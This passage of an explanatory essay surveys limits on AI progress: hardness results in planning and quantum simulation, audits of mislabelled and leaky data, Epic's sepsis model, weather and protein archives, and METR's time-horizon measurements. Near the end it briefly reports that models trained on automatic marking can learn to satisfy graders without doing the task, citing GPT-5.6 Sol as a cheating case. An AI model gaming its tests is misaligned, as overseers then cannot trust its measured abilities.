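One such problem is exact planning far ahead when the planner can't see everything. A rescue robot in a collapsed building needs a plan that covers whatever its sensors may report. If the sensors can return any of ten readings at each of 20 steps, the plan must cover 10²⁰ possible sequences. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that finding the best plan of this sort is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough plan exists. Engineers therefore use approximate programs that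 keep a running estimate of the situation, simulate a sample of possible futures a short way ahead, choose an action and then plan again. The results can be very good, but they come without a guarantee, which matters when a regulator wants one.

The other is the exact simulation of many interacting quantum particles. A full description of 50 particles with two states each takes 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about 18 petabytes of memory, and each additional particle doubles that. Chemists mostly use density functional theory, which replaces the full description with the density of electrons at each point in space. It works well for many molecules but poorly for some materials in which electrons strongly affect one another, including high-temperature superconductors. AI models trained on density functional calculations run far faster but reproduce their errors. A quantum computer could simulate how these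 systems change over time, but finding their lowest-energy state is hard in the worst case even for a quantum computer.

### "Intractable" and "no good algorithm known yet"

Hardness proofs exist for both planning and quantum simulation. People sometimes also call a problem intractable just because nobody has found a fast method, which is much weaker evidence than a proof, especially now that AI models search for algorithms.

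A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects a number of towns. Twenty towns have about 2.6 × 10²³ possible trees, four million times the number of salesman's tours, but the cheapest tree is easy to find by repeatedly adding the cheapest cable that doesn't close a loop. It was an open question whether an algorithm that uses no random choices could always finish in linear time, meaning a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. The best known algorithm of this kind exceeded linear time by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could build.

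In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). Aaronson quotes them as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, and that they checked, simplified and clarified the work. Aaronson's wife Dana had spent about two years on the problem. Cable companies gain almost nothing, because the older methods were already fast, but the result shows that experts can fail for decades to find an algorithm that exists. It is not evidence that fast algorithms will also be found for NP-hard problems, because nobody had ever shown that a linear-time method for minimum spanning tree was unlikely to exist.

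The evidence that a problem has no faster algorithm can be thin, as Gasarch shows in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). It includes notes he wrote two years earlier, which he described as dated, adding that this was the point. The notes discuss why experts believed that two much-studied problems, one of them finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, had no algorithms substantially faster than the known ones. Gasarch's reasons were that many people had tried to find one and that he himself believed none existed. He had a better reason in the case of SAT, since a fast algorithm for it would also solve every other problem in NP quickly.

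Even a well-supported hypothesis about hardness can be wrong. The exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, held that the steps needed to solve SAT grow like 2 to the power of a fixed fraction of n, the number of variables, even when each condition in the formula involves only three variables (3-SAT). Theorists had derived many other hardness results from it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model refuted the hypothesis in October with no human input, and an OpenAI model did the same. The results derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but they need new proofs.

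OpenAI's algorithm will make no practical difference to engineers. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, whereas the observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The method also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating tours into SAT adds too many variables, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

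An open question about how fast a problem can be solved sometimes ends with a proved limit. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. AI systems had lowered the exponent to 2.37117 by August 2026 and to 2.25 in October. In late November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent for methods built from arithmetic operations. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that such a proof might be possible.

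### Is human-like AI itself intractable?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues made the most ambitious use of complexity theory against AI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claimed to prove that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from data. Their argument, as Michael Guerzhoy restates it, runs as follows:

1. Human behaviour supplies examples, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. In every situation, some behaviours count as human-like.
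2. An engineer may draw as many examples as time allows and use any learning method. The method succeeds if it has a reasonable chance of finding a program, below a given length, that picks human-like behaviours slightly more often than random choice would.
3. There is another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the examples are strings of bits with yes-or-no labels. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which, and theorists have proved it intractable.
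4. A method that met the standard in step 2 would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Feed it the labelled strings and test the program it returns. If the program beats a coin toss, a perfect predictor exists.
5. So no fast method can meet that standard. Since real engineers have worse data and less freedom, their task is at least as hard.

The conclusion is striking because the bar in step 2 is very low. But *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap between steps 2 and 4. Step 2 requires a method that works on human behaviour. Step 4 applies that method to labelled strings from any source that a computer can sample quickly, and a method that learns from people might fail on those. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every such source, and theorists have known since the 1980s that some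 simple rules are unlearnable in this sense.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning tasks that computers have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, yet neural networks have classified those photographs well since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

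Van Rooij has suggested that the restriction to sources a computer can sample quickly is significant. Guerzhoy answers that the restriction still allows data that is nothing like human behaviour, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess. A learning method can be built around such regularities, as image-recognition networks are built around those of natural images.

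The proof could perhaps be repaired by finding some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. One candidate is people's ability to carry out algorithms, including encryption, with pen and paper. But if the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become easy, and if they leave out a secret key, we can infer little about human-like intelligence from a failure to predict the result. Guerzhoy hasn't proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, and doesn't claim to. His objection to the 2024 proof still seems decisive, because step 4 does not follow without the assumption he identifies.

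### A test for claims of intractability

When somebody says that intractable algorithms block AI in a field, five questions usually settle how seriously to take it.

1. What exactly is the problem? "Biology is too complex" names no input, no output and no measure of size, so no theorem applies to it.
2. Is there a proof of hardness, or only a record of failed attempts? If there is a proof, does it depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP?
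3. Does the field need the exact best answer every time? Simplified versions of protein folding are NP-hard, but biologists are glad of a predicted structure that is nearly right.
4. How do existing programs perform on the field's own cases, at the sizes that occur there?
5. Do people already do the job acceptably? Human brains have no known way around NP-hardness, so it can't explain why a machine fails at something people manage.

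Delivery routing fails this test at the third question, and driving fails it at the fifth. Long-range weather forecasting fails at the second, because small errors in measuring today's weather limit it. The claim is much stronger for designing a new high-temperature superconductor by calculation alone. That problem is well defined and has been the subject of hardness results, and the usual approximations break down on the materials of interest. No human expert can do it either, so for now somebody has to make the material and measure it.

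## What audits of data and predictions show

An AI system has to learn from recorded examples when nobody can calculate the answer, and faults in the records carry over into the system. Researchers have looked for such faults by relabelling test sets, rerunning published analyses, interviewing engineers and testing a commercial product on patients its developer had never seen. They keep finding the same few problems in very different fields. Bad data is usually a reason to expect delay rather than failure, but a few outcomes seem to stay hard to predict however good the records are.

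### Wrong labels, missing groups and stand-ins

A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "goldfish" for a photograph of one. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. They used a trained model to flag items for which it strongly favoured a different label. Five paid workers then judged each flagged item (only a sample in the two largest datasets), and the team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

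About half of the labels that the model flagged were wrong. These errors made up at least 3.3% of all labels on average across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to 10% in a collection of 50 million quick sketches. The real rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the labels that the model did not flag.

In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or nearly 6%. For about half of these, most of the workers agreed on a better label. In the rest, the photograph showed two of the listed things, or neither, or the workers disagreed, so some of these photographs have no single correct label. Correcting the labels did not change which models ranked highest. On the mislabelled photographs, though, larger models reproduced the original mistakes more often than smaller ones, and so scored worse once the labels were corrected.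 A company with messier data than ImageNet's could therefore pick the wrong model if it relied on its own test scores.

A dataset can also have accurate labels but too few examples of some groups. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a test set, and a model is right 70% of the time for that group and 98% of the time for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still 96.6%. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found a similar gap in commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Every program misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Sometimes researchers remove difficult cases themselves. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study of autism diagnosis that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

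Records often lack the outcome people want to predict, so engineers train on a related one. Many American health systems used a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much each would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. In a 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues tested it on about 50,000 patients. Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the program rated them as healthier than they were. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

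The program predicted costs well, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have exposed the problem. Obermeyer's team worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which removed 84% of the disparity. The repair was quick by medical standards, but it required someone to notice the problem and the hospital to have recorded a better measure.

Distribution shift is a different kind of failure, in which the training data is fine but the model is used on cases unlike it. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, give the example of eye-disease models that were trained on clean images and failed in use because of small specks of dust on the images.

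In 2020, Google researchers interviewed 53 people who were building AI for purposes such as cancer detection, landslide warning and suicide prevention. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on East and West Africa. The researchers asked about "data cascades", in which an early problem with data causes further trouble later, often after the system is in use. Of the people interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% two or more in a single project. The consequences included costly rework, abandoned projects and harm to the communities the systems were supposed to help.

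The 92% is not a failure rate for AI in general, because Sambasivan and her colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and chose fields where mistakes are dangerous and digital records are often scarce. The interviews are more useful for explaining why data problems persist. Engineers knew that data quality mattered, but their field rewarded them for building models, and the damage usually appeared long after it would have been easy to prevent.

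### A worked example of data leakage

Data leakage makes a model look better than it is, because the training data contains information that would be unavailable in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a simple case in which a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was already taking blood-pressure drugs.

Other leaks are harder to spot. A hypothetical dataset has records of 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have a disease. Each record has five measurements, all random numbers unrelated to the disease, so no model can do better than chance on new patients.

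Because sick patients are rare, the analyst balances the groups with a standard method called SMOTE. It takes a real sick patient, finds another with similar measurements, and adds an artificial sick patient whose measurements lie on the line between theirs. After 8,000 additions, there are 9,000 sick patients and 9,000 healthy ones. The analyst then sets aside a random fifth of all these records as a test set.

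The test set now holds about 1,800 sick patients, of whom about 1,600 are artificial. Each artificial patient is derived from two real patients, its parents, and each parent has a one-in-five chance of being in the test set too. Both parents are in the test set for only 4% of the artificial patients (1/5 × 1/5). For the other 96%, at least one parent is in the training data, usually with about a dozen other artificial patients derived from it. A model can therefore score very well by memorising where the sick patients in the training data lie, without learning anything that would help with a new patient.

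Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, ran an experiment with random data of this size. They measured the results by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.95 when they added the artificial patients before splitting the data, but 0.48 when they split the data first and added artificial patients only to the training part.

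The same mistake produced a series of apparent breakthroughs in predicting premature birth. The studies all used one public dataset of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the womb, only 38 of them from pregnancies that ended early. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt eleven studies that they suspected of adding artificial cases too soon, and came close to the published results only when they made that mistake. One study had reported an AUC of 0.994. Its rebuilt version scored 0.993 with the mistake and 0.62 without it, the highest of the eleven corrected results.

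### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews in which researchers had found errors of this kind in their own fields. Together the reviews covered 17 fields and identified 294 affected papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. In law, one review found problems in 156 of the 171 papers it covered.

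These totals don't show what share of all such research is wrong, because Kapoor and Narayanan were looking specifically for reviews that reported errors. Their own study of civil war prediction is more informative, because they searched systematically and reran the analyses. They found 12 papers on civil war prediction that tested their predictions on separate data and shared their complete code. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex AI models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

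Three of the four papers used data in which missing values had been filled in using the training and test records together. The fourth used variables that partly measured the outcome itself. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models were no better than the old method in three cases, and in the remaining case their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

The errors were probably in the most exciting papers because leakage produces impressive results, which journals are more likely to publish. Leakage is a likelier explanation when a paper reports that AI can suddenly predict an outcome that was long hard to predict, using a modest set of old records, than when it reports a small improvement. The best protection is to test the model on data the researchers have never had access to.

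### The Epic sepsis model

One widely used hospital model that went through such a test predicts sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so the model scores each patient's risk. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released it in 2018 and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the university's researchers later tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and got an AUC of 0.63.

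Most of the gap came from the labels. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. It also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic built its model on about 405,000 patient encounters, roughly ten times as many as Michigan used in its test, but having more records did not correct the faulty labels.

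The alerts were of little use in practice. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model raised an alert for 18% of all hospitalised patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs elsewhere from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

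Epic released a second version in 2022, which addressed the earlier criticisms and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had just switched. This time the outside results supported the company:

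| Measured on | First version, AUC | Second version, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own test sites | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Outside hospitals | 0.63 (Michigan, 2018–19) | 0.82–0.92 |
| The same four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |

Better data practice repaired much of the damage, but the new version took four years to produce, and almost four more passed before a large outside study confirmed it.

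The second version still transfers poorly between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on the model for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the total. Wong and colleagues add that alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Clinical trials are needed to determine whether the alerts save lives.

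### Language models as readers of records

Older prediction models mostly used the numbers and codes in a patient's record and ignored the written notes, where a doctor might explain that a fever followed surgery and did not suggest infection. Language models can read those notes. Supreeth Shashikumar and colleagues at the University of California San Diego added one to their sepsis model in 2025. When the original model's prediction was uncertain, the language model searched the notes for signs of other conditions that resemble sepsis. In a test on 2,500 patient encounters, the combined system caught 72% of sepsis cases, and 53% of its alerts were correct. Doctors who reviewed the false alarms found that 62% of those patients had bacterial infections, so many of these alerts were still worth checking.

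That share of correct alerts is at least twice what Wong and colleagues found for Epic's second version, but the hospitals, patients and scoring rules differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. They still suggest that some of the data people called missing was already in the record, in a form that software could not use.

Language models can also help clean data. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2025), Omer Nahum and colleagues had several language models flag doubtful labels in datasets used to test whether one text is factually consistent with another. Correcting the labels raised the models' measured performance, because many of their supposed mistakes were labeling errors. The method resembles Northcutt's, but a model that can read the text and give a reason makes checking faster.

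Epic has gone further by training models on the records themselves. In 2025, Shane Waxler and colleagues reported turning the histories of 118 million patients into sequences of events, such as diagnoses, tests and prescriptions, and training models to predict the next event, much as language models predict the next word. On most of 78 tasks, these models matched or beat models built for a single task. This approach greatly reduces the work of preparing data for each new question. But the models still predict what clinicians will record, which was also the problem with the first sepsis model. If doctors in some hospitals routinely miss a disease, a model trained on their records may correctly predict that they won't diagnose it, even in patients who have it.

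### Two fields that had good data

Biologists spent half a century building the dataset behind AI's best-known success in science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven known structures. Laboratories added more by methods such as firing X-rays at protein crystals, which could take months or years for a single protein. Journals later began requiring researchers to deposit each structure they published.

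By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures. Its American managers estimate that determining one costs about $100,000 on average, which would put the cost of the whole collection at roughly $17 billion. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on these structures and on large databases of protein sequences from many species. The sequences help because two parts of a protein chain that touch tend to change together as the protein evolves.

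Biologists also had a test whose answers nobody could train on. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have given teams the sequences of proteins whose structures were not yet public. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, about as close to the measured structures as a good experiment would come. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold succeeded quickly once the method existed, but a forecaster who counted only from 2018, when DeepMind first entered the contest, would miss the previous 47 years of work.

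Developers of AI weather models also inherited their training data free from governments, which had paid for it in order to forecast the weather. Forecasters keep records from satellites, balloons, ships, aircraft and ground stations, but these leave gaps and contain errors. A reanalysis combines them with a physics-based model to produce a complete, consistent map of past weather, hour by hour. Most AI weather models train on a reanalysis called ERA5, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began producing in 2016. By early 2019 it had released the years from 1979 onward. Gathering the observations cost far more than producing the reanalysis. The latest series of four American geostationary weather satellites alone cost about $11 billion.

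AI models trained on ERA5 now outperform the best physics-based models on many standard measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. The European centre put its own AI model into daily service in February 2025, and the American weather service followed in December. Adoption took only about three years from the first competitive models, partly because forecasting centres already had users and computers and routinely scored every forecast against what happened.

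AI models learn to forecast the weather from about 40 years of records, although experts once thought the archive could never be large enough. A forecaster without any physics could look for a past day whose weather matched today's and predict that the same weather would follow. By one estimate, finding good enough matches would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models instead learn a general rule for how the weather changes from one step to the next, and can apply what they learn from storms in one region to similar storms elsewhere. The estimate, like the old forecasts about Go, held only for the methods known at the time.

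The archive of past weather still limits how well AI models forecast unprecedented extremes, the events that matter most to emergency planners. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models perform poorly on these extremes, and they cite a 2026 study in which physics-based models forecast record-breaking events better.

Few other fields have an archive like either of these, and robotics does not. Judging by the Protein Data Bank, a field that hasn't started collecting data would probably wait decades for an archive if each example needs its own experiment. The wait could be much shorter if machines can record examples automatically, or if useful records already exist and the field only needs a better way to read them.

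### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Even perfect archives might not make the weather predictable a month ahead. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that small errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Extrapolating from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks for forecasts of a particular day's weather. In 1969 Edward Lorenz proposed a reason: errors in the smallest movements of the air grow fastest and then spread to larger ones, so each further improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less. More recent simulations put the limit at 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

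Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast from a starting time in 2020, compared it with the weather that followed, and slightly changed the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this hundreds of times for each of 732 starting times. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. For 61 of these starting times, they adjusted the conditions to fit 32 days of weather, and the forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days.

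Nobody could have issued these forecasts, since the method requires knowing the weather in advance. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that starting conditions exist from which a model can stay accurate for a month. Overfitting is a worry because they chose the starting conditions to match the weather that followed, but they could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as they had to match, which reduces that risk.

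The paper also tested the improved starting conditions in another AI model, Pangu-Weather. If the conditions were simply closer to the true state of the atmosphere, they should have helped Pangu-Weather about as much as GraphCast. But Pangu-Weather's error fell by at most 21%, in forecasts four days ahead. Much of GraphCast's gain therefore probably came from errors in the starting conditions that happened to cancel the model's own errors.

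The result also depends on how errors grow inside AI models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the models they tested lack the butterfly effect, because their training data leaves out small, fast movements. In a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, large-scale errors grew about eight times more slowly in a model given only the slow variables than in the full system. They also ran four versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, the growth of tiny errors was much closer to what physics predicts, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

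Leaving out the small movements improves AI models' forecasts but makes the models weaker evidence about the limit, because a model without the butterfly effect can't show that the real atmosphere lacks it. The two-week figure is an estimate and may be somewhat low, but these experiments give little reason to expect reliable daily forecasts a month ahead by the 2040s.

### Predicting how lives turn out

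Physics explains why weather forecasts fail, but there is no comparable theory for human lives, so researchers have had to find the limits of prediction by trying to predict them. The largest organised attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. It used data from a study of more than 4,000 children born in large American cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families when the child was born and at ages one, three, five and nine, and had recorded almost 13,000 variables.

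The organisers gave teams these records, along with half of the results from a new round of interviews at age 15. The teams had to predict six outcomes for the other families, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers withheld the answers, which ruled out most of the leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. 160 teams submitted valid predictions, with methods ranging from simple statistics to the most advanced machine learning of the day.

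Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale where guessing the average for every family gets 0 and perfect prediction gets 1. The best score was about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables chosen by a specialist did almost as well as the winners.

The teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, which is a poor basis for training a complex model, so their results do not show that lives are unpredictable. Using today's language models to analyze the interviews might also improve the predictions. Researchers could test whether more families would help by training a model on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and seeing whether accuracy is still rising at the end. If it has levelled off, they need to measure something new, or the outcome depends on events that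 have not happened yet.

Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length to find out why the predictions had failed. They concluded in 2024 that unpredictability should be expected in many tasks of this kind, even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Some of what shaped a child's life was missing from the survey, and some of it happened after the last interview that the teams could see. A longer questionnaire can deal with the first problem, but one given when a child is nine can't record later events, such as a parent's death when the child is twelve.

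Civil war is even harder to predict because political scientists get new examples only when wars break out, whereas hospitals can record more patients and laboratories can measure more proteins. One of the papers that Kapoor and Narayanan examined had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data. Its reported AUC was 0.85, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95.

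## How fast measured ability grows in software, mathematics and office tasks

A company training a programming model can generate millions of exercises and have a computer mark every attempt, so programming doesn't have the shortage of examples that hampers civil war prediction. AI has improved very quickly in fields where exercises can be generated and marked this way. Among these fields, software has the longest record of measurements.

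AI models outgrow ordinary benchmarks too quickly for those tests to track the models' progress over time. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

### From task times to a time horizon

METR's tasks range from a few seconds to many hours of human work. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview with one of METR's researchers, gives examples. An easy task is to read a list of file names and pick the file likely to contain a password. A harder one is to write 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small data file, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the hardest is to repair a neural network after somebody has scrambled its internal codes for words, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

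METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how these tasks become a single number. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks against the clock. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. An AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer, then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

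log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the agent's chance of success, a reflects the agent's ability, and b sets how steeply its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b), the value of t at which p is one half.

The best model of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. Its odds of success roughly doubled each time the task became half as long, which gives these chances:

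| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| Under 1 minute | 99% |

The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

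### The first comparison across fields

Almost all of METR's own tasks involve software, so its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) covered nine existing benchmarks from several fields, using published scores instead of new experiments. Where a benchmark reported only an overall percentage, METR assumed the usual slope for the curve relating success rate to task length and calculated the time horizon that would produce that score.

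Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, science questions and contest mathematics, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer visually, clicking through websites and ordinary programs, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Self-driving improved more slowly. No field showed growth clearly slower than exponential.

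The method works only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR calculated no horizon in two cases where this was not true. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, and on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, one model's success had no significant relation to the price of the job.

Several of these tests have since become too easy for AI models. Rein says the science benchmark is mostly solved, and the news agency AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Models have also improved at using computers. OSWorld, one of the benchmarks METR used, consists of chores that take a person about two minutes, and people complete about 72% of them. The best AI system completed 42.5% in the spring of 2025, and in March 2026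 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test.

Applying METR's shortcut to the 75% score gives a computer-use horizon of very roughly seven minutes. The best software horizon at the time was about twelve hours. So the computer-use horizon seems to have been about a hundred times shorter, even though the AI had passed the human score.

### Software models outgrow the test

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a software horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes at the end of 2025, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours by May 2026. That is almost eight doublings in about three years, or one every five months.

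METR's notice on the Mythos result warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks on which it fails, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. The same shortage had already affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes a comment in which Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

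The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. As of *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. But if the error affects only the long tasks, for example because METR used stronger people for harder tasks, the growth rate would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

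In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth on METR's chart thus took less improvement than it appears to have taken. Above 30 minutes the old assumption holds fairly well, so the criticism applies less to recent models.

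On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended than the old ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The exponential growth has therefore continued past the limit of the old tasks, though the exact level of ability is uncertain.

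### Why checkable tasks move first

Much of the recent growth comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Suppose a model tries a programming exercise 16 times and four of its programs pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above average and a failing one is 0.25 below it. The training software then adjusts the model to make the steps in the passing attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 pass, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the exercise, so training needs exercises that the model solves only some of the time.

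This kind of training can take millions of attempts, so it is practical only if marking is quick. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of a million attempts would need more than 80 working years to mark them all. A computer can run a set of software tests in seconds.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model on automatically marked exercises without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

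*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speedup on a fourth measure, in which models work without outside tools. Companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work, but there was also too little earlier data to detect a change reliably. Automatic marking may not fully explain this pattern, because AI companies employ programmers and sell to them, which gave the companies strong reasons to work on programming first.

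One weakness of automatic marking is that a model can learn to satisfy the marking program without doing the task. METR's staff check every evaluation for such cheating and correct the scores. In June 2026 METR said it could not give a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Metavert lists this as a case of a model cheating.

### Mathematics from exercises to open problems

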